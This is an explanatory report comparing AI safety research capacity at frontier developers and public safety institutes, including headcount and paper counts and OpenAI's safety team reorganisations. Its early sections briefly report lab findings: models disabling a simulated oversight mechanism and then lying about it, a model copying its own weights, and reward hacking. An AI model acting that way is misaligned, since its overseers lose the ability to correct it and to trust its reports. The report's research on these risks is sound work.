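# AI Safety Research Capacity in Frontier Developers and in Public Institutions

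## What is being compared: AI developers, public institutes and AGI-specific risk

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Universities and non-profit groups do some of this work, but two other kinds of organisation have most of the access it needs. The first is the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have their own safety teams. The second is the technical institutes that governments have founded since November 2023 to test the companies' models and do research. Comparing the two requires knowing which risks are at issue, how a company makes a model, and who the companies and institutes are.

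### AGI, alignment and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, meaning tasks that need no body, such as analysis, writing and programming. There is no settled threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put it at human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a lower bar, roughly the median human, and reserves the word superintelligence for systems far above people in virtually every domain. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful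 way and that a definition nobody can measure barely counts as one. This objection matters less for comparing safety work than for dating the arrival of AGI, because the risks in question grow with a system's breadth and independence, even before it reaches any threshold.

Alignment is the tendency of a model to use its abilities in line with what people intend or value. Misalignment is the opposite tendency, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, because training had rewarded going to that spot as much as collecting the coin. In another experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were correct, but didn't make the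 answers more accurate.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions also differ here, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* has a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If, for one afternoon, a developer could not reliably switch off a model, that would meet the European definition but probably not the stricter one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found the differences between the two significant and proposed its own taxonomy.

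Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe version: a system must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some considering human extinction plausible and others considering such catastrophes implausible. In their report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities, but that judgement is now a year old and rests on evidence published before December 2025. Even then, laboratory tests had produced parts of this behaviour. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then gave false accounts of what they had done.

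### Where AGI-specific risk ends

AGI-specific risk is severe harm that arises because a system is general and acts autonomously, above all loss of control. For example, an AI agent with access to its developer's servers could copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to machines elsewhere and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down. In at least one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model given the chance copied what researchers had presented as its own weights.

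Misuse is different because a person intends the harm. When a criminal has a chatbot write malware, the system may be doing exactly what its user asked. Everyday harms need no ill intent. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its strategy, calls these everyday harms mistakes. It argues that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can reduce them drastically because there is no adversary to defeat. The strategy therefore concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Bengio and colleagues similarly narrowed their scope between editions, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

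Cyber and biological misuse are borderline cases of AGI-specific risk. A person chooses the target, as in other forms of misuse, and some of the relevant tools are narrow models that developers train on biological or chemical data. The case for counting cyber work as AGI-specific is that an agent able to break into a server for a criminal could also use that skill to disable monitoring or resist shutdown, so a single test yields evidence about both dangers. The case for biology is weaker and rests on the scale of the possible harm and the breadth of help that a general model can give to someone without training. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

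Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even aligned AGI would bring a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think other techniques could, in principle, improve alignment without doing so. If they are right, a count of safety work that excluded misuse would miss part of the danger, while a count that combined all safety work would hide how little of it concerned loss of control. Recording work on misuse and work on loss of control separately avoids both errors.

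### How a company makes a model, and where safety research can enter

Bengio and colleagues describe AI development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. A developer first collects and cleans text, images and other material, then runs pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Safety research at this stage mostly concerns the data, since a team can remove material on dangerous subjects before the model learns from it.

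Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Alignment research can influence the model most directly at this stage, because much of the model's behaviour takes shape here. Researchers can change what the training rewards, expose the model to inputs designed to make it fail, or look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied. A safety team must be part of this process to alter the model rather than only report on it.

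The company may then use the model internally before any customer does. *Leading AI companies*, the research group Epoch AI's industry data page, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Internal use matters a good deal for loss of control because an agent working inside a developer may be able to reach the code, the chips and the weights. Researchers can monitor the agent's written reasoning, limit its permissions, and design "AI control" measures meant to work even if the model is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about this internal use or these safeguards.

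Outside testing before release is called pre-deployment testing. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, which require different test set-ups. OpenAI used both internal and third-party evaluations for *GPT-6 Astra*, and ran some of its hacking tests without the public version's safeguards to measure what the model itself could do. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 78.5% for an earlier OpenAI model. A low score would be harder to interpret, since Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up. Much of this testing has depended on the companies' consent, though Siegler (2026) reported in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide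 release.

A developer can release a model by selling access and keeping the weights, or by publishing the weights for download. If it keeps the weights, its staff can watch for abuse, improve the filters and withdraw the model if necessary. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its safeguards are easier to remove, so most of the safety work has to happen before release. By Epoch AI's measure of cyber skill, the best open-weight models in October 2026 were only six to seven months behind closed models.

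A developer's own researchers can thus enter at every stage. A government institute usually arrives for the testing, when the model is nearly finished.

### The developers in late 2026

No official register of frontier developers exists. For the 2023 summit, the British government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted by White & Case). Under that definition, the list of frontier developers could change with every model release. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database has no formal criteria for inclusion, and covers firms that are near the frontier or commercially important.

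Test scores are a firmer basis for comparison. Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table shows each developer's best score among models released by mid-August 2026.

| Developer | Home country | Best-scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
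| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | United States | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling-Small | 150.2 |
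| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so gaps in points can be roughly converted into time. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with a score that the trend line had reached in early February, about five months before. Mistral's model, from April 2026, was about fifteen months behind the line. The leading developers have since released newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

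Epoch AI still lists the Grok models under xAI, but SpaceX now releases them, according to Hess (2026) in *Release of GPT-Live and Grok 4.5 shows boundaries of the new AI*. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so counting by ownership would place it differently from counting by where researchers work. ByteDance has no model in the index, yet Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* names it among six of the most notable Chinese AI companies, with Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Microsoft and Amazon are missing because Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* classes them as cloud companies, although both have trained models.

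Nearly all the developers are American or Chinese, however one defines the group. El Periódico's *Quién es quién en la carrera por el dominio de la inteligencia* (2026) counted six leading companies from the United States, six from China and one from the European Union in June. According to Fortune (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at least six months earlier than many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had expected.

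### The government institutes

The public side of the comparison began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023) records that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint declaration on the first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that AI should be safe and human-centric. It also identifies particular risks from frontier AI, including misuse and problems of control.

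On the second day, a smaller group produced something more practical. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It lists neither China nor any Chinese developer. According to a UK government press release, the governments also shared the aim of putting public money into their own ability to test models and study their safety. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced partnerships with an American institute and the government of Singapore. Other states later founded their own bodies. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

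The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, is a research organisation inside a government department. It tests leading models before and after their launch and funds research elsewhere. It lists alignment, control, autonomy and cyber misuse among its subjects, so it works on both AGI-specific risk and misuse. Its work on autonomy covers whether systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. AISI has the authority of a state behind it, but companies own the models it tests.

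The comparison raises three questions. Where are safety teams placed within the developers, and how close are they to decisions about training and release? Which states have a public body that works on AGI-specific risk, rather than on AI policy in general? Is safety work distributed across companies and countries in the same way as capability development?

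## What counts as safety research capacity and how it has been counted

Safety research capacity is what an organisation can apply to safety research: people, money, computing power, access to models, and authority over how a company trains and releases them. A full comparison of developers and public institutes would measure all five, but outsiders have mostly counted staff, papers and job postings because these are publicly visible. Their counts differ severalfold, largely because they disagree about what counts as safety.

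### The five parts of capacity

Analysts usually express staff numbers in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time or the equivalent in part-time work. Money pays staff salaries and funds work elsewhere. Computing power limits which experiments researchers can run. For example, to find out whether a training method makes a model deceptive, they have to train a model that way, often several times. Access ranges from typing questions into a public chatbot, to testing a model without its safeguards, to reading its weights and changing its training. Authority is the power to require a test, alter the training or delay a release.

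Universities have many researchers but little access to AI companies' internal data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the generative AI research of six American universities with that of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities produced 795 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies produced 383. Yet only the companies could see users' conversations, internal incident reports, fine-tuning data and the results of internal tests. Outsiders studying how models behave in real use had to rely on press reports of incidents and a few sets of chat logs.

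A team inside a developer may have the opposite problem, with excellent access and plenty of chips but no ability to change what the company does. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of a Bloomberg column, reports that OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 with a promise to spend 20% of the company's computing power on safety research, then dissolved the team within a year. The column also cites former employees of the developers who say they rarely saw a company hold back a model over safety concerns.

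Computing power can also substitute for staff. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that it increasingly uses its model Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, as reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Since April 2026, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, had been worth more each month than its staff costs excluding stock awards. A small safety team with a large computing budget may therefore do work that once required a larger team, and a headcount would not show this change.

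### Which work counts as safety

Researchers disagree about which work counts as AI safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences. No peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with safety, so for that field they added work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection. Whether a paper counted as safety research therefore depended partly on who wrote it. In their sample, safety researchers mostly try to anticipate harm from AI capabilities, while ethics researchers study injustice and harms that have already occurred. Both groups are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but about 95% of the papers hardly engage with the other field.

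Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) use a narrower definition in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They looked for research on developing systems that are "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". This excludes work on bias, privacy and repairs to systems already on the market.

A comparison centred on AGI-specific risk can reasonably count work as safety research if it investigates or reduces severe harm from a capable general model, even if the work also helps to sell the model. Work on severe misuse meets this test and is counted in a separate column. Several common activities are still hard to classify.

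Only some work on training chatbots to refuse requests counts as safety research. A model may learn to decline questions about nerve agents and requests for offensive jokes through the same procedure, but only the former involve severe harm. Research into making such refusals withstand deliberate attack counts as misuse work, while routine tuning of a product's manners does not count. The line is blurry in practice because reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind much of this training, began as a safety method and turned out to make models far more helpful. Classing everyone who works on it as safety staff would greatly increase a company's apparent safety headcount without any change in the work being done.

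Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal numbers what the model is representing and why it acts as it does. It counts as safety research even when it improves products, because a tool that could reveal whether a model is deceiving its overseers bears directly on loss of control. Delaney and colleagues expect that understanding models better will also make it easier to design useful ones, and they see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Excluding research with a commercial benefit would remove much of the field. Human feedback and interpretability together made up 50 of the 80 papers in their count, and a company can learn how to make a model more capable even from testing for dangerous abilities.

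Only some cyber defence work counts as safety research. Measuring how well a model can break into computers counts, and so does checking whether an agent can get around the limits on its own permissions. A tool sold to customers to find bugs in their software is a product and does not count. The staff who protect a developer's servers are harder to classify, since a thief who copied the weights could remove every safeguard. They are best left out of a count of research capacity because most of their work is ordinary corporate security, even though it is important for safety. Delaney and colleagues also exclude preventing model theft from their definition.

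Child protection also falls outside the count. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. That harm is grave, but a simple companion bot could cause it without being general or acting autonomously. Strauss and colleagues would probably object to drawing the line here, since they complain that companies neglect harms from products already in use. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and similar high-stakes areas. The objection is partly fair, because a count of work on loss of control should not be read as a measure of whether children are safe.

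Whether policy staff count towards safety research capacity depends on what they do. In June 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) described several hires from outside engineering. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academic posts for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, two philosophers had joined Google DeepMind, and the former White House adviser Dean Ball had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. An economist who studies wages is not doing safety research in the relevant sense, but someone who drafts the rule on which test results should stop a release contributes to the authority part of capacity and should be counted in a non-technical column beside the researchers.

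### Counting people

In early 2026, for the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked the large developers how many people they employed on safety. They declined to say, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. It identified 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Of these, 119 were at Anthropic, the only company with a separate figure in the column.

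Glass.ai's method was likely to cause both overcounting and undercounting. The firm counted people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are outsiders paid for reporting flaws. Some of these people were probably not among the 11,000 employees. The firm also included security work and efforts to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis, so the 373 are not all working on AGI-specific risk. A web search can't find employees whose public profiles give no information about their jobs, and Olson concedes that the method probably missed relevant staff.

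OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none offered a better one, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the most specific objection, saying that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, according to Mint. This may well be true, since an engineer who builds the system for monitoring agents might work on an infrastructure team and never mention "safety" in a profile. But a company can make the same claim about almost any employee, and nobody can check it without a list of roles.

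Safety staff as a share of total headcount is also a flawed measure, because headcount includes sales, legal and office staff. If a company with 119 safety staff among 2,000 employees hired 1,000 salespeople, the share would drop from 6% to 4% with no change in its research. Safety researchers as a share of all researchers would be more informative, but the developers have not published the figures needed to calculate it.

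A September 2025 estimate of the whole field used a stricter definition. Its compiler listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess at each one's staffing. He estimated roughly 600 FTEs on technical safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in his estimate for 2022. One published version of his lists gave the following numbers for the developers and public bodies.

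| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | not listed | 10 |
| European AI Office | not listed | 50 |

This table lists a combined 85 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Six months later, Glass.ai found more than four times as many people at those three companies and xAI. Hiring can explain some of the difference, but the table's compiler also aimed to include only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, which excludes most of the people Glass.ai counted under its broader criteria.

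Readers immediately disputed the estimate, and one of their main complaints was that its figures for developers were too low. One was surprised at how few researchers it listed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought that Google DeepMind's team alone had more than 40 members. The compiler accepted that he might have underestimated both companies and left out many employees who worked on safety part of the time. A third reader noted that the non-technical list included Google DeepMind's staff but not those of Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, and argued that it should cover all the developers or none. The compiler agreed to add more of them, and the version of the list used in the table includes OpenAI but still omits Anthropic and xAI.

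Other critics questioned the total. A researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 FTEs thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. An academic argued that the estimate counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so missed university researchers who do the work under another name. A commenter noticed that the compiler had always revised past years' figures upwards, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher. That would mean about 900 to 1,200 FTEs in technical safety in 2025.

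The growth rate is weaker evidence than the total. The compiler calculated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year, but he had assigned each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding. For example, Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a start-up. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

### Counting papers and posts

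Papers are easier to verify than job titles. Delaney and colleagues searched a large preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for papers published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers that a company had posted on its site or whose first author was affiliated with the company. They judged relevance mainly from the title and abstract, and assigned each paper to one category.

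Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) and 9 about testing for dangerous properties. Only 7 papers, or 9%, addressed loss of control directly. Three of these studied whether models seek power, three studied whether models report their beliefs honestly, and one built a deliberately misaligned model to experiment on. None studied how to control a model that its developer does not trust. The 9% is a lower bound, because better feedback or interpretability might also help people keep control. The count is also more than two years old.

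Even a careful count can change substantially because of a simple error. The first version of IAPS's count, still described on its *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* page, had 61 papers. The team then found that faulty code had excluded relevant work, and the corrected total was almost a third higher. Unpublished research is a more lasting problem, because counts of papers miss it. A company may not publish a defence because doing so would help attackers or competitors, or because nobody wants to write the paper.

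Strauss and colleagues used a wider definition, covering reliability and the whole life of a product, and classified papers with a language model. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. They also show that the ranking of developers depends on the measure used. Google DeepMind published the most safety papers, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's were cited more. A single missing paper can also distort citation totals. The dataset lacked OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers it did include had fewer than 18,000 combined.

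A more recent list, Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025*, includes 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. The review says these are some of each company's outputs, drawn from public papers and blog posts, and that they mostly capture work that is easy to write up. The counts are therefore a poor basis for calculating each company's share of safety research.

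None of these lists shows whether a company is becoming more or less interested in safety. Finke tried to measure this in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index since 2023. He gave the titles to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He sorted the items into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, but it clearly fell at Anthropic, which surprised him.

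Finke was cautious about what this meant. He had to count a post on a company's front page the same as an entry in an index of papers, although the two are different. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. Anthropic might also have kept its safety work steady while the teams behind products such as its coding assistant began to post more.

Replies to Finke's analysis pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which he had not searched. He said he would probably need to produce a second version. Until somebody adds those posts, the downward trend is weak evidence that Anthropic does proportionally less safety research, because the company may have moved its publications there.

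Another reply raised the deeper problem that developers rarely publish research that improves their best language models, even though Finke had expected successful results to come out after about six months. Suppose a developer runs 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes 15 of the safety projects but only 15 of the other 80. Half of its publications will be about safety, although only a fifth of its projects were. Google DeepMind's share is distorted in the other direction because it publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its language model research than it may be. The secret safety research that Delaney and colleagues worried about also lowers the share. Because so much safety and other research is unpublished, publication shares can't show how a developer divides its effort.

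### Counting job postings

Job postings show what a company wants to do next. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined open roles at the leading developers in early March 2026. Research of every kind made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Denain and Hutcheson did not report safety roles separately, and some may be classified under engineering or policy, so the research figures are only a rough ceiling on safety research hiring.

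Job postings are also a poor guide to existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson note that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Judged by its postings, a company that filled its safety team last year would look uninterested in safety this year. The postings do support the point that, as sales teams expand, safety staff will shrink as a percentage of the workforce unless developers hire for safety just as fast.

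On the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that promotes work on AI risk, nearly half of the developers' postings in early 2026 called for information-security skills. Counting those jobs as safety research could double the total.

### One developer under two definitions

Anthropic is the only developer with a narrow count, a broad count and a total headcount available from about the same time. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026) gives the size of its workforce in February 2026. The 40 technical researchers in the field estimate are 2% of that workforce, and Glass.ai's 119 safety workers are 6%.

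The dates don't quite match, because the narrow count is from September 2025, when the company was smaller. According to Rai, Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If it grew at a steady rate, the company would have had about 1,400 employees when the compiler made his estimate, and the narrow share would be around 3%, still half the share under the broad definition.

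Anthropic's own definition would give a still higher share. In February 2026, each additional 100 people it classed as safety staff would have raised the share by five percentage points. If it had counted 300, the share would have been 15%, without any change in its employees or their work.

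## Where safety teams have sat inside OpenAI

The influence of a developer's safety staff depends on where they sit in the company, however many there are. A safety team can be separate from the researchers who build the models or merged with them. Its head may report to the chief executive, the head of research or somebody lower down. The team may be able to delay a release, or only to give advice. The board may also have a committee that oversees the team and can overrule management.

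These features don't always go together. A separate team may have no say over releases, while a merged team can have a good deal of say if its members run the tests a model must pass. OpenAI is the most useful example because it has tried several arrangements since 2023 and many people who worked in them have spoken publicly. Most of them had already left when they spoke, often unhappily, so the public record is skewed towards criticism.

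| Team | Period | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling AI far more capable than people | Dissolved after both leaders resigned |
| Preparedness | From 2023 | Assessing models for catastrophic risks | Status disputed since July 2026 |
| Safety Systems | From 2023 | Deploying models safely | Under a research vice-president since July 2026 |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Closed, staff moved |
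| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Closed, seven staff moved |

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI founded the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, spread over four years. The company's supply of chips was growing fast, so that amount would soon be a much smaller share of the total.

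In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported that the Superalignment team's computing budget had never come close to the 20% OpenAI had pledged, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Superalignment had its own staff, a chief scientist at its head and a public pledge behind it, but it still depended on other managers for chips.

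By the end of 2023, Superalignment was one of three safety groups at OpenAI. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) describes how OpenAI stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and divided the work among the groups. Safety Systems took on the safe deployment of models, Preparedness took on safety assessments, and Superalignment continued to work on long-term safety.

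The arrangement lasted about five months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*).

Other researchers were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people OpenAI had employed on AGI safety remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The 14 or so who left included another co-founder, John Schulman. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated their departures, and described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

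The figure is one critic's count, but OpenAI did not offer its own. It is close to the September 2025 field estimate of 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, although the two counts use different criteria. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Some of the work therefore continued after Superalignment ended, but without a leader of Sutskever's rank to argue for it.

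### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next team to close was AGI Readiness, an advisory team under Miles Brundage that studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI disbanded it when Brundage resigned in October 2024. Its economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the other staff were going, according to Fortune (2024).

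Fortune also linked his departure to earlier disputes over what people at OpenAI could publish. Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint two months before, describing a "chilling effect" on research into AGI risks and the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. Such limits are especially damaging to an advisory team, which doesn't train models or approve releases and so has little influence except through persuasion.

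Mission Alignment was smaller still. Chief executive Sam Altman announced it on 25 September 2024, the day chief technical officer Mira Murati said she was leaving, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". He resigned that July.

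Mission Alignment had seven people promoting OpenAI's mission, which was no substitute for Superalignment's research on how to control superintelligence. Gizmodo therefore overstated Mission Alignment's role when it described the team as Superalignment's apparent successor. The closure of Mission Alignment is weaker evidence about OpenAI's technical safety work than the two teams' names suggest.

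### Safety joins research

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected far more people. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who already led alignment and became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head under Glaese.

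Chen's stated reason for the merger was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them after shorter intervals, which put more demands on safety staff. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke's job had already ranged from designing rewards used in training to evaluating models for dangerous abilities. Safety staff were therefore already involved in model development before the merger, which settled which executive they answered to.

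Glaese in turn reports to Chen, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, which treats this structure as more important than the number of safety leaders who have left. If a specialist in biological risk objects to a model, the objection goes to Jain, then Glaese, then Chen before it reaches anyone outside the research organisation. Any of the three may well agree with it, but Chen is also responsible for producing better models.

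Several others left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, along with Heidecke and Achiam. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer were also leaving, and one of Axios' sources called the wider departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The safety staff's departures were part of a broader upheaval before a planned stock-market listing, so they can't all be read as protests.

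### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team changed leaders repeatedly before anyone reported its end. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023 to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before release. OpenAI moved him to another research job the following year, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him that July. By April 2025, Candela had stepped down to return to hands-on technical work, calling himself an intern, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. An internal Safety Advisory Group took over the governance side. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the team.

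In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Dent's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for biological and cyber risks, in what the company called "streamlining". Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Scandinaro stayed at the company to focus on AI that can improve itself.

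"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement that also appears in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggested, since in both the work continues and different senior people are responsible for different risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added the denial to an article based on the Financial Times report and noted that nobody disputed the division by subject. Scandinaro's new subject also matches one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement.

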